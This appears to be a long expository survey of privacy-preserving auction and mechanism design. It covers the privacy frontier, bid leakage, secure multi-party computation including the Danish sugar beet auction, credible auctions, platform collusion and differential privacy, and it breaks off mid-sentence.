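The sealed-bid second-price auction fails the pivotality condition. When Ann wins and pays 3, the auctioneer also knows whether her value is 5 or 6. The difference could affect the outcome only if a rival's value were in that range, but then Ann wouldn't be paying 3. The auctioneer can therefore avoid asking whether her value is 5 or 6 without telling her anything new, as in an ascending auction. Gao and Tang prove that, for any protocol in which everyone sends a single message without hearing from the others, pivotality is necessary as well as sufficient.

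The November 2025 version also places the ascending-join auction on the frontier, a claim that Gao and Tang leave out of their revised conclusion. The auction protects some losing bidders' privacy from the auctioneer, but a bidder who is first asked "Above 4?" learns that the second-highest value so far is 4.

More complicated protocols can be on the frontier without meeting the conditions. Suppose Ann's type is *a* or *b*, Ben's is *x*, *y* or *z*, and neither sees the outcome. Ann's type affects the outcome only if Ben's is *x*, and the difference between *y* and *z* never matters. The auctioneer asks Ben for his exact type, and then asks Ann for hers if he said *x* or *y*. The auctioneer could choose the outcome without distinguishing *y* from *z* or asking Ann at *y*. But if Ann were asked only when Ben's type was *x*, she would learn his type from being asked. Nobody has yet found a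 complete description of the frontier, partly because removing one question can increase or decrease what a bidder learns.

### Combining formats

A designer who dislikes both extremes under the first-price rule can combine them. In the *descending-then-sealed-bid* protocol, the price falls to a threshold, and if nobody has accepted by then, everyone submits a sealed bid. Suppose Ann and Ben have whole-number values from 1 to 5, Ann goes first at each price, and the sealed stage starts after both have refused at 4. For simplicity, assume they bid their values.

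| Values | Auctioneer learns | Ben learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 4, Ben 2 | Ann has 4; Ben has at most 4 | Ann has 4 |
| Ann 3, Ben 2 | Ann has 3; Ben has 2 | Ann has 2 or 3 |

The protocol protects the loser from the auctioneer if the winner's value is high, and protects the bidders from each other if both values are low. Lowering the threshold protects bidders from the auctioneer in more cases and from their rivals in fewer. Gao and Tang suggest that this arrangement might be attractive if bidders with high values are likely to return, since the auctioneer could use what it knows about them in later sales, and if bidders with low values face fiercer competition from one another after the auction.

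The *descending-holdout* protocol protects the privacy of one chosen bidder, the holdout, from the auctioneer. Everyone else submits a sealed bid, and the highest becomes a reserve price. The auctioneer then offers the object to the holdout at falling prices until the holdout accepts or the price reaches the reserve. If the holdout never accepts, the bidder who submitted the highest sealed bid wins and pays that bid.

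With Cara as the holdout for the painting, Ann bids 3.33 and Ben bids 2. Cara refuses every price down to 3.33, and Ann wins. The auctioneer learns Ann's and Ben's values, but only that Cara's is below Ann's. Ben learns only that he lost. Cara can work out from the last offer that Ann's value is 5. Keeping Cara's exact value from the auctioneer therefore reveals Ann's value to Cara, and Ben has no more privacy than with ordinary sealed bids.

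Both protocols are on the frontier, so privacy alone gives no reason to prefer either to a standard auction. The choice depends on who could do the most harm with the information. Gao and Tang contrast a single procurement contract, where a firm may mainly want to hide its technology from competitors, with online advertising auctions, where the same auctioneer can use old bids to set new reserve prices.

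### The limits of the result

The auctioneer in this model exchanges messages with one bidder at a time, and neither side may randomise. These restrictions exclude trusted devices and cryptography, which can avoid the theorem's limits. It is still useful to know what plain questions can achieve before adopting anything more elaborate.

The choice rule is also fixed, including the functions that turn values into bids under the first-price rule, so the results don't show whether a different rule would protect people better. They also don't show whether bidders would follow every protocol on the frontier. If the rule is strategy-proof, the designer can delete the branches that no combination of types would reach, and then nobody can gain by departing from the prescribed answers while the others follow theirs. This isn't guaranteed under a first-price rule, because a bidder may learn something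 useful from the protocol before she has to answer. The impossibility theorem would still hold if a requirement about incentives were added, because that could only reduce the number of protocols available.

A more serious omission is that bidders in the model don't change their bids to protect their privacy. In the first version of their paper, Gao and Tang describe how bidders might do so. If Ann waited a little longer in a descending auction and still won, she would get a tighter upper limit on her rivals' values, and they would infer a lower value for her. Both effects could benefit her later, so concern for privacy may push prices down, though the model doesn't measure by how much.

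Some of what bidders learn may also help them. A bidder who sees more of the auction may find it easier to decide what to do and to notice if the auctioneer breaks the rules.

### When bids leak

The comparison between formats also assumes that bidders learn only what the protocol tells them. Online, participants may intercept bids before they reach the auctioneer. Some financial traders place their computers next to an exchange to react to orders before others do, and on many blockchains anyone can inspect transactions before they are confirmed. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, ask what a designer can achieve when she cannot control such leaks.

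In their model, the designer chooses a game with one or more stages, and several players may move at the same stage. Everyone sees the moves from earlier stages. Faster players also see what slower players do at the current stage before choosing their own moves. The designer doesn't know who is faster and can't make the rules depend on it. Players know whose moves they can see, but may be unsure who can see theirs.

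In a first-price auction, leaking a bid can cause the item to go to the bidder who values it less. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Without leaks, both bid half their value, so if Ann's value is 5 and Ben's is 3, she bids 2.5 and beats his 1.5. Now suppose Ben can see Ann's bid and wins ties, and Ann knows this. She wins only if Ben's value is below her bid, but her best bid is still half her value. Ben can now match her 2.5 and win, even though he values the item at only 3.

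This makes the auction inefficient whenever Ben's value is between half of Ann's value and all of it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average price falls from 3.33 to 2.5. (The October 2025 version of the paper states that revenue falls by half, but the winner always pays what Ann bid, which averages 2.5.)

An equilibrium is *leakage-proof* if, whatever the pattern of leaks, players who see others' moves can do no better than to act as if they hadn't. Häfner and colleagues show that an equilibrium is leakage-proof if no player would want to change their plan after seeing all the moves the others are making at the same time.

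Their main theorem concerns a designer who wants each type of each player to have a particular expected payoff, however much that player can see. The designer may also require particular outcomes, such as an efficient allocation. A game can guarantee these payoffs and outcomes under every pattern of leaks only if, once the designer has removed any unused branches, it has a leakage-proof equilibrium that achieves them. The converse holds because players in such an equilibrium ignore whatever leaks.

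The proof considers a leak that occurs with probability close to 0 and shows everything to one player, chosen at random. As this probability approaches 0, the behaviour of players who see nothing approaches an equilibrium of the game without leaks. If a player could gain by using leaked information against that behaviour, they would earn more than the payoff the designer had fixed when they saw everything, which would contradict the assumption that payoffs don't depend on leaks.

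For the common formats, the consequences are as follows:

- A second-price auction is leakage-proof, because bidding one's true value remains the best choice after seeing the other bids. An ascending auction is too.
- A sealed-bid first-price auction need not be, as Ben's behaviour shows.
- A descending auction is leakage-proof if the auctioneer asks one bidder at a time, since there are then no simultaneous moves to leak. If several bidders can accept at once and a lottery breaks ties, it is not.

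The descending and sealed-bid first-price auctions lead to the same bids in standard theory, but leaks break this equivalence.

Protection against leaks doesn't have to reduce the seller's revenue. When bidders' values all come from one distribution that satisfies a standard regularity condition, a second-price auction with the right reserve price earns as much as any auction could, with or without leaks. A leakage-proof mechanism can also earn more than any strategy-proof one. In an example with two bidders and two identical objects that must both be sold, Häfner and colleagues construct a mechanism of four public yes-or-no questions that earns 191/45 (about 4.24), compared with 38/9 (about 4.22) for the best strategy-proof mechanism.

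But a mechanism can be leakage-proof without being private. That series of questions is leakage-proof because everyone hears the answers anyway. A sealed-bid second-price auction is also leakage-proof, although an ascending auction dominates it on privacy. Leaked information won't change what happens in a leakage-proof auction, but a competitor can still use it afterwards. If sealed first-price bids leak, the format loses the advantage that put it on the Privacy Frontier, which was hiding the bids from rivals.

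The auctioneer may also be the source of the leak. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) studies sellers who can pass early bids on to bidders who still have time to respond. It defines an auction as leakage-resistant if sellers never do this in equilibrium.

Mistaken fears of a leak, however, can benefit the seller. Häfner and colleagues describe a first-price auction in which both bidders wrongly believe that the other can see their bid. For the distribution of values in their example, each bids more than in the ordinary equilibrium, and the seller earns more than the theoretical maximum for bidders with correct beliefs. If one bidder really can see the other's bid and both understand how likely that is, the seller's gain from such fears can't make up for what the better-informed bidder saves.

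## How far does cryptography remove the conflict?

Leaked bids do little damage if nobody can read them. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a function of their secrets and learn only its result. It can replace the honest clerk, so it is not subject to the limits on a designer who questions people one at a time. Participants must still trust something other than the clerk, and the designs differ mainly in what participants must trust.

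### Adding numbers that nobody sees

If a protocol needs an honest majority among the bidders, each bidder has to rely on its rivals. The bidders can instead give the computation to a few servers run by organisations with different interests, so that only the servers need an honest majority.

Suppose three farmers, Ann, Ben and Cara, want to buy 5, 3 and 2 tonnes of a good at a given price, and three servers must compute the total demand. As in the honest-majority method for bidders, each farmer chooses a random line whose height at 0 is the farmer's quantity, and sends its heights at 1, 2 and 3 to the first, second and third servers respectively. The lines have slopes 4, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 11.

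| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben's 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Cara's 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The sums lie on a line that falls by 2 at each step, so its height at 0 is 10, the correct total. A single server learns nothing about any farmer's number, but two servers together could reconstruct all three lines.

The servers can also multiply, which lets them compute any rule with finitely many possible inputs, as long as they follow the protocol and fewer than half of them pool their data.

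Without an honest majority, privacy has to depend on *hardness assumptions*, such as the belief that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. Under such assumptions, a computation can stay private even if all but one of the participants collude. The remaining participant may never get the answer, though, because the others can stop taking part once they have seen it.

### Splitting the auctioneer in two

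Naor, Pinkas and Sumner (1999), in *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design*, applied hardness assumptions to an auction run by two operators. The auctioneer advertises the sale and collects encrypted bids. An *auction issuer*, perhaps a bank that serves many small auctioneers, supplies a scrambled program that computes the winner and the price.

The issuer first writes the auction as a circuit of simple logical steps, called gates. For example, an OR gate might take one bit from Ann and one from Ben. The issuer picks two random keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1: A0 and A1 for Ann, B0 and B1 for Ben, and C0 and C1 for the result. It then encrypts the result keys in a table.

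| Keys needed to open the row | Contents |
|---|---|
| A0 and B0 | C0 |
| A0 and B1 | C1 |
| A1 and B0 | C1 |
| A1 and B1 | C1 |

The issuer scrambles the order of the rows. If Ann's bit is 1 and Ben's is 0, the auctioneer receives the keys A1 and B0, which look like random numbers. Together these keys open one row, and the auctioneer takes the key inside, C1, to the next gate without knowing which bit it represents. The issuer provides a list that translates keys into bits only for the final result. Two people cannot compute an OR privately without hardness assumptions, but this method, which relies on such assumptions, does so easily.

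The auctioneer gets the right input keys through a form of *oblivious transfer*. Ann's encrypted message lets the auctioneer obtain A1 but not A0. The auctioneer doesn't learn which bit the key stands for, and the issuer doesn't learn which key the auctioneer received.

This is as simple for the bidders as an ordinary sealed-bid auction, since each sends one message to the auctioneer. Neither operator alone learns more about the bids than the outcome reveals, even by colluding with some bidders. But the two operators can read all the bids if they collude with each other.

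The split also helps bidders check the result. The auctioneer can obtain a valid final key only by running the circuit. It therefore publishes the key, and bidders compare it with a list the issuer has signed. The auctioneer could still enter a fake bid, but it would not know how close to Ann's bid it could safely go. A corrupt issuer might supply a circuit that always names a friend as the winner. To deter this, the auctioneer can ask for several scrambled copies, have the issuer unscramble some for inspection, and run the rest. Naor and colleagues thought that two copies might be enough, because an issuer caught cheating even once would lose its credibility.

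However, Juels and Szydlo report in *A Two-Server, Sealed-Bid Auction Protocol* that one of the two servers in the original design could change bids almost at will without anyone noticing. They proposed a repair that keeps most of the design.

### Envelopes and a ballot box

*Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2008) uses no hardness assumptions and no operators who work out of sight. Its mediator performs every action in public, so everybody can check it.

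A crude version works for Ann and Ben if they each have only four possible bids. The mediator seals the 16 possible outcomes in envelopes and lays them out in a grid. Ann secretly moves the row for her bid to the top, Ben secretly moves the column for his to the left, and the mediator opens the envelope in the top left corner. But Ben might look inside the envelopes while he has them to himself. The grid also grows so quickly that, if each report were 150 bits long, it would need more envelopes than there are elementary particles in the universe.

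In Izmalkov and colleagues' construction, participants hand over their sealed reports at the start and do nothing more. Five envelopes encode each bit, and the mediator computes with them using four operations: AND, NOT, copying a bit and tossing a coin. Each operation is a fixed series of public steps, some of which use a ballot box to shuffle a few envelopes. Any envelopes the mediator opens during the computation reveal only random noise, and the last ones contain the outcome. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of logical operations in the choice rule.

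Izmalkov and colleagues prove that every mechanism with finitely many possible reports has such a *perfect implementation*. Each participant's strategies correspond one to one with those in the original mechanism and lead to the same outcomes. No group of participants, however large, learns more than it would from the original. The implementation therefore preserves all the usual equilibria and makes collusion no more attractive. Protocols that need an honest majority protect less well against collusion, because a dishonest majority can read the others' secrets.

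People must now trust the equipment instead of a mediator. The envelopes must look identical, hide their contents and keep them unchanged until someone opens them. The ballot box must shuffle at random without anyone learning the order. Izmalkov and colleagues preferred paper to a trusted computer because computers leak information. For example, researchers had reconstructed cryptographic keys by measuring how much current a machine drew. Izmalkov and colleagues call their paper "unapologetically theoretical", and shuffling envelopes for every logical step would be tedious.

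### Danish sugar beets

In January 2008, Danish farmers used secure multi-party computation to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. The EU had cut its support for the crop, and production rights needed to move to the farms where they were worth most. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes this as the first large-scale practical use of the technology.

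Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beet, was renegotiating the farmers' contracts and could have used their bids against them if it had run the auction alone. But nobody could run the auction without Danisco, because it administered the contracts and some of them served as security for farmers' debts to it. Danisco, the growers' association and the research project therefore each ran one of three servers.

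Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers added up supply and demand in secret-shared form, then used binary search to find the price at which the two were closest. This took only about 12 comparisons, and the servers could safely reveal each result because it can be deduced from the final price. A first-price or second-price auction would be harder to run this way, since the number of comparisons grows with the number of bidders.

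With 1,229 bidders, the computation involved about 9 million numbers. Some farmers' computers took up to a minute to encrypt a bid, but the auction worked, and about 25,000 tonnes of production rights changed hands. About 80% of those who answered an online survey said it was important to them that their bids stayed confidential. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that few would have known how the system worked. The survey is therefore better evidence of demand for privacy than of demand for this technology.

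The security was also fairly modest. The designers assumed that all three operators would follow the protocol, and any two of them could have pooled their data to read every bid.

Bogetoft and colleagues asked whether they had needed the full computation. In a cheaper system, one party could have collected the encrypted bids, removed the names, shuffled the bids and passed them to a second party to decrypt. The second party would not have known whose bids they were, but would have seen how much farmers wanted to trade at every price other than the clearing price. A monopolist like Danisco could in principle use that information when pricing changes in processing capacity. The researchers found it hard to say how much this mattered in practice, and chose the full computation partly to avoid having to decide. Otherwise, the parties would have had to agree on who could see which data and who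 was responsible for leaks, which might have stalled the project. The researchers did the work for free, so the auction doesn't show that the method is commercially viable.

### A "fully private" protocol with flaws

Felix Brandt designed a first-price auction protocol that bidders can run without servers. It was meant to reveal only the winner and the winning price, but *Brandt's Fully Private Auction Protocol Revisited* (Dreier, Dumas and Lafourcade, 2012) identifies several ways to attack it.

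The protocol relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to prove that she knows the secret exponent *x* in a public number *v* = *g*^*x*. She picks a random *r* and sends *z* = *g*^*r*. Ben replies with a random challenge *c*, and she answers *s* = *r* + *cx*. Ben checks that *g*^*s* = *z*·*v*^*c*. The random *r* masks *x*, so Ben learns nothing about *x*.

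In this interactive form, a cheat can pass Ben's challenge on to Ann, alter her answer and present it as proof of a related secret. Dreier and colleagues showed that a dishonest bidder could use this trick to strip away the random numbers that hide the losing bids. The seller could then work out everyone's bid. Brandt had advised using a non-interactive version of the proofs, which blocks this attack. But the protocol also didn't authenticate messages, so an attacker who controlled the network could still discover the bid of any bidder they chose. Bidders would have had trouble spotting any of the flaws that Dreier and colleagues found, but the researchers proposed fixes for all of them.

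### An auctioneer who may cheat

One way to stop an auctioneer from exploiting bids is to hide them, and another is to choose an auction in which the auctioneer cannot profit from cheating. In 2020 Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called an auction *credible* if the auctioneer, who is also the seller, cannot profit from any *safe* deviation. A deviation is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, even if the explanations for different bidders contradict one another.

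A sealed second-price auction isn't credible, because a bidder can't tell an invented rival bid from a real one. A sealed first-price auction is credible but not strategy-proof.

An ascending auction can be both if it has the right reserve price. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If there is no reserve and Ben leaves at 3, the auctioneer could pretend that Ben is still bidding until the price reaches 5. Ann would still buy with probability 5/7, for an expected revenue of 3.57, more than the 3 available at once. With a reserve of 5, lying no longer raises expected revenue. If Ann's last rival leaves at 6, for example, pushing the price to 7 gives an expected revenue of 7 × 3/4 = 5.25, less than the 6 available at once. But with this reserve, the painting stays unsold if nobody values it at 5 or more.

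Ascending auctions are slow, and Akbarpour and Li proved that this is unavoidable. Their *trilemma* is that no revenue-maximising auction can be strategy-proof, credible and limited to a fixed number of rounds at once.

Cryptographic *commitments* offer a solution. A commitment hides a bid until the bidder opens it, and the bidder can't change the bid in the meantime. In a *deferred-revelation auction*, bidders send commitments along with a deposit, and open them only after the auctioneer has told everyone which commitments it received. Without deposits, the auctioneer could commit to fake bids of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, wait for Ann to reveal her bid of 5, and then open only the first two, so that Ann pays 4.5 instead of 3. If the deposit lost by refusing to open a commitment is larger than the gain from such tricks, the auctioneer has no reason to try them.

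How large the deposit must be depends on the likely values. The theory uses the *virtual value*

*φ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*),

where *F*(*v*) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most *v*, and *f* is the density. For values spread evenly between 0 and 10, this is 2*v* − 10, which reaches zero at the best reserve price, 5. Earlier researchers had found sufficient deposits for selling one item when *φ* rises by at least some fixed positive amount for each unit increase in *v*. This rules out distributions in which extremely high values are too common.

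Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, proved that the same deposits work for sales with several winners if the possible sets of winners form a *matroid*. In a matroid, every subset of a possible set is also possible, and a smaller possible set can always add some member of a larger one and remain possible. Selling ten identical items meets this condition, as does setting a separate quota for each region. The condition fails if Ann wants a whole building while Ben and Cara each want one of its two floors, because neither Ben nor Cara can win alongside Ann.

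Selling several items gives the auctioneer new ways to cheat. For example, it could announce eleven items when it has ten, as long as one of its own fake bids wins. Ganesh and Zhang put all messages on a public ledger, such as a blockchain, so that the auctioneer cannot give bidders conflicting information. They also show that the auction is not credible unless the sets of bidders who can win together form a matroid.

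These auctions keep the auctioneer honest but do little for privacy, because all bidders eventually have to open their bids. A deferred-revelation auction on a public ledger reveals to everyone the bids that a sealed second-price auction reveals only to the auctioneer.

### Proving that secret rules are fair

The designer may also want to keep information private. Suppose the designer is a seller with cost *c*, and the buyer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The seller posts the price that maximises expected profit, (*p* − *c*)(10 − *p*)/10, which is (10 + *c*)/2. A buyer who sees a price of 7 and knows how the seller calculated it can infer that the cost is 4, which may be a trade secret.

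The seller could give the price to a mediator, but mediators can't always keep secrets. Goethe once left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who told the publisher, and the publisher could then offer exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, replace the mediator with zero-knowledge proofs. For the posted price, their protocol has three messages:

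1. The seller sends a commitment to the price, with a proof that the hidden rule is individually rational and incentive compatible.
2. The buyer reports her value, say 6.
3. The seller announces that there is no sale and proves that this follows from the committed rule.

The buyer can safely report her true value because the seller fixed the price before hearing it. She learns only that the price is above 6 and therefore that the cost is above 2. If she had reported 8, she would have bought at 7 and could have worked out the cost exactly.

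Canetti and colleagues prove that the method works for any mechanism and any number of participants. Their *hiding* condition requires that, when two different mechanisms meet the same requirements and produce the same outcome from the same reports, someone who sees all the messages from both, in random order, can tell which is which with probability at most 1/2 + *ε*. Their *committing* condition requires that a designer who breaks the rules fail the participants' check with probability at least 1 − *ε*. Both conditions rest on hardness assumptions, and *ε* can be very small.

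The protocol protects the seller's secrets but not the buyer's. The seller learns that the buyer's value is 6, although any value below 7 would have led to the same outcome.

### What survives on platforms

Many auctions now run on a platform that belongs to neither the buyers nor the seller. It might overcharge the buyers, underpay the seller or help one buyer against the rest. Anyone can also join under several false names. Chung, Wu and Shi (2025), in *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, ask which of these incentives to cheat a designer can remove. They define five conditions:

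- *Buyer incentive compatibility*: no single buyer gains by departing from the protocol.
- *Seller incentive compatibility*: the seller alone does not gain by departing from it.
- *Platform incentive compatibility*: the platform alone does not gain.
- *Platform-seller incentive compatibility*: the platform and the seller do not gain by cheating together. This is close to credibility.
- *c-platform-buyer incentive compatibility*: the platform does not gain by cheating together with up to *c* buyers.

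Each condition has an *ex post* version, which must hold even if the cheaters know all the other buyers' values, and a weaker *Bayesian* version, which must hold on average given what the cheaters believe about those values.

The platform's fee causes the first difficulty. Suppose the platform keeps 10% of the price in a second-price auction where Ann bids 5 and Ben bids 3. If Ben is colluding with the platform, he can bid 4.9 instead, which costs him nothing and raises the fee from 0.3 to 0.49.

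No cleverer commission solves this. Hold the other bids fixed, and let *x*(*b*), *p*(*b*) and *μ*(*b*) be Ben's chance of winning, his expected payment and the platform's revenue when he bids *b*. Let *b*′ be a slightly higher bid. If Ben's true value is *b*, the platform's gain from a bid of *b*′ cannot exceed his loss, or the two would collude:

*μ*(*b*′) − *μ*(*b*) ≤ *p*(*b*′) − *p*(*b*) − *b*[*x*(*b*′) − *x*(*b*)].

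Buyer incentive compatibility also requires that *p*(*b*′) − *p*(*b*) be at most *b*′[*x*(*b*′) − *x*(*b*)], since otherwise a buyer with value *b*′ would bid *b*. Together these give

*μ*(*b*′) − *μ*(*b*) ≤ (*b*′ − *b*)[*x*(*b*′) − *x*(*b*)].

If bids rise in steps of one cent, Ben's whole bid can add at most one cent to the platform's revenue. Lowering every bid to zero, one buyer at a time, shows that the bids can add hardly any revenue in total. With one item and 1,000 buyers, the limit is less than eight cents. The platform can still charge a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the bids.

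The second difficulty is that something about the result must be public. Suppose Ann, Dan and many others value an item at 5, Ben values it at 3, and Dan colludes with the platform. In an honest second-price auction, the price would be 5. But the platform can tell Ben and the seller that Dan is the only high bidder, so Dan wins and pays 3. It can tell Ann and the others that many people bid 5 and that they lost the tie. Each story is plausible, so the participants could discover the lie only by comparing what they were told. Publishing the price would prevent this, because Ann would see that she should not have lost at 3.

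Chung and colleagues prove that without such a channel, no worthwhile auction can satisfy both the buyer condition and the platform-buyer condition for one colluder. Their proof assumes either that there is no system for verifying who sent a message or that the seller sends no messages. Protecting bidders from a dishonest platform can therefore mean telling the losers a price that a sealed-bid auction could have kept from them.

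If the platform may collude with two buyers, no auction that gives buyers any real benefit satisfies both conditions. If an auction satisfies the buyer condition and protects ex post against the platform and seller acting together with unlimited computing power, it can never raise more than some posted price would. When each buyer sends only one message, the same limit holds, up to a negligible amount, even with bounded computing power and the Bayesian conditions. The limit holds in that case because the platform and seller could invent rivals for Ann if she paid more with rivals than alone.

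Multi-party computation does not remove these limits, because it computes the right result from whatever bids it receives, including fake ones. The restriction on fees and the impossibility with two colluding buyers remain even if two or three separate organisations run the platform, as in the Danish auction.

An ascending auction with a suitable reserve price and a fixed platform fee comes close to what is possible. It satisfies the buyer and platform conditions, and the platform-buyer condition for one colluder. Under a standard restriction on the distribution of values, it also satisfies the Bayesian versions of the other two conditions. Cryptography's main contribution here is speed. Chung and colleagues achieve the same incentives in a fixed number of rounds, with total work roughly proportional to the number of participants. They know of no general-purpose multi-party computation that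 runs in a fixed number of rounds with total work growing more slowly than the square of that number. Their protocol needs less work because it only makes cheating unprofitable, which is a weaker guarantee than full multi-party computation provides.

### What the outcome still reveals

Even with perfect cryptography, people can draw conclusions from the outcome. In the Danish auction, the servers revealed the quantity each farmer would trade at the final price, so Danisco learned this about every bidder. Izmalkov and colleagues treat such disclosure as inherent in the mechanism and do not try to reduce it.

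The information that outcomes reveal can also add up over time. Suppose Ann bids her true value of 5 in three encrypted second-price auctions for similar paintings. A notice after each auction gives the winner and the price. She wins at 3, wins at 4.5, and then loses when the price is 5.2. Anyone who reads the notices and assumes her value hasn't changed can place it between 4.5 and 5.2, although nobody saw a bid. Preventing that would require publishing less or changing the outcomes, for instance by adding noise.

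## Can an efficient outcome hide the preferences that produced it?

Noise makes an outcome less informative, but also less likely to be the best one. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2006, gives a way to measure the protection. Let *M* be a randomised procedure, and let *t* and *t*′ be two lists of types that differ in only one person's entry. *M* is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

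Pr[*M*(*t*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*t*′) ∈ *S*].

For *ε* = 0.1, *e*^*ε* is about 1.105, so a change in Ann's type can raise the probability of an output by at most 10.5%. If an observer knows everyone else's type and thinks two types equally likely for Ann, then after seeing the output the observer will think one at most 1.105 times as likely as the other. A looser version adds a small number *δ* to the right-hand side, so that rare outputs may reveal more about her type.

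In work on differential privacy, "mechanism" means any randomised algorithm, even one that publishes the average of some medical records and gives nobody a decision to make. Differential privacy limits only what the output reveals, so the designer still receives everyone's type unless a cryptographic protocol replaces the designer.

A deterministic mechanism can be differentially private only if it chooses the same outcome whatever people's types are. Suppose two lists of types lead to different outcomes. If we change the first list into the second one person at a time, the outcome must change at some step. The probability of the new outcome then jumps from 0 to 1, which no *ε* allows. Leung and Lui (2012) point out in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* that a differentially private mechanism therefore cannot always choose the best outcome.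 It can get close if there are enough people and they all share one outcome.

### The exponential mechanism

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has to choose one of ten plans for a park, and each person values each plan at somewhere between 0 and 1. In 2007 Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed the *exponential mechanism*, which chooses option *r* with probability proportional to

exp(*ε* *q*(*t*, *r*) / 2Δ).

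Here the score *q*(*t*, *r*) is the total value of plan *r* to the town, and Δ, the most that one person can change any score, is 1.

If Ann changes her report, each score moves by at most Δ, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most *e*^(*ε*/2). Each probability is one exponential divided by the sum of them all, and that sum also changes by a factor of at most *e*^(*ε*/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*.

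The loss is also easy to bound. A plan whose score is *x* below the best has a probability of at most exp(−*εx*/2Δ). If there are *R* plans, the chance of choosing any plan that falls short by *x* or more is at most *R* times this. Setting that chance equal to *β* and solving for *x* gives the bound in the survey by Pai and Roth (2018), *Privacy and Mechanism Design*: with probability at least 1 − *β*, the chosen plan's score is at least

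max *q* − (2Δ/*ε*) ln(*R*/*β*).

With ten plans, *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.05, the loss is at most 20 × ln 200, or about 106. That is noticeable but not ruinous for the town, whose total could be as high as 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of people, so it is the same for a city of 100,000, where a loss of 106 is negligible, and for a village of 100, where the bound is useless.

The mechanism is more likely to choose the town's best plan when that plan has a larger lead. If the best plan's total is 600 and the other nine plans have 500 each, the mechanism chooses it 94% of the time, but this falls to 58% if the lead is only 50.

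### Why lying gains little, and honesty too

McSherry and Talwar also noticed that differential privacy weakens the incentive to lie, even without payments. If Ann's utility is between 0 and 1, changing her report can change her expected utility by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, so a lie can gain her at most *e*^*ε* − 1, which is about 0.105 for *ε* = 0.1. If *k* people lie together, they can change each member's expected utility by a factor of at most *e*^(*kε*), so small groups also gain little.

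The gain is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose there are only two plans, the other 999 people's reports leave them tied, and Ann values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.4. If she reports these values truthfully, the first plan wins with probability 50.1%. If she exaggerates and reports 1 and 0, it wins with probability 51.2%. Exaggerating raises her expected value by about 0.0011, or $1.12 if a value of 1 means $1,000.

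But Ann gains even less from being honest. If she swapped her two values by mistake, she would lose about 25 cents. Pai and Roth credit Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz with the objection that, under differential privacy, any report is almost as good as any other. Ann might not bother to work out what the plans are worth to her, and if many people are equally careless, the town will choose a plan that suits preferences nobody has.

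Making reports binding can help. In an example from Pai and Roth, a seller has unlimited copies of a program and uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price, with revenue as the score. Everyone whose reported value is at least the price has to buy. A single buyer's report hardly affects the price. But a buyer who reports too much may have to pay more than the program is worth to her, and if she reports too little she may miss a bargain. With *n* buyers, the seller's revenue falls short of the revenue from the best single price by an amount of order log(*n*)/*ε*. An earlier strategy-proof auction could fall short by order √*n*, so the seller gains considerably by accepting approximate truthfulness.

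Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz made truth-telling exactly optimal in a similar way. According to Leung and Lui, they combined the private mechanism with a "punishing mechanism" and added a stage in which people react to the outcome. Suppose a town choosing sites for two libraries uses the private mechanism nine-tenths of the time. The rest of the time, it picks the sites at random and lets each person use only the library nearer to their reported address. If *ε* is 0.01, a lie gains at most about 0.01 under the private mechanism. If the same lie lowers the liar's payoff by 0.2 on average under the punishing one, lying leaves them worse off overall, because the expected loss of 0.02 exceeds the expected gain of about 0.009 at most. The town gives up some efficiency whenever it picks the sites at random. Leung and Lui also warn that the reaction stage may undo the privacy. In this example,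 anyone who sees which library Ann uses learns something about her address. They suggest checking a few people's reports instead, which is possible for facts such as age or income.

Zhiyi Huang and Sampath Kannan used payments. With Δ = 1, the exponential mechanism's probabilities *p*(*r*) are exactly those that maximise

Σ *p*(*r*) *q*(*t*, *r*) + (2/*ε*) *H*(*p*),

where *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*r*) ln *p*(*r*) is the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The designer can therefore treat the entropy term as one more participant and charge each person for the loss they cause everybody else. (In the second-price auction, Ann pays 3 because her presence costs Ben a painting worth 3 to him.) Ann's utility then equals the whole sum minus a part that she cannot influence, so she does best by making the designer maximise the true sum. In the example with two tied plans, an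 honest Ann pays about 6 cents. If she exaggerates, she pays $6.25 for a gain of $1.12.

Ann's exact bill depends on other people's reports, so the designer has to protect the bills as well. Leung and Lui note that a truthful and private mechanism may stop being truthful if people also value their privacy.

### Goods that give away who wanted them

The park is a single outcome for everyone, so it reveals little about any one resident. An allocation of private goods can reveal much more. Suppose each of many people wants one of two medicines, and an outsider can see who receives which. Even if there is plenty of both, differential privacy rules out any method much better than assigning the medicines by coin toss.

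To see this, fix everyone's preference except Ann's. Let *a* be the probability that she gets the first medicine if she wants it, and *b* the probability that she gets the second if she wants that one. If she wants the second, she gets the first with probability at most 1 − *b*. Differential privacy therefore requires

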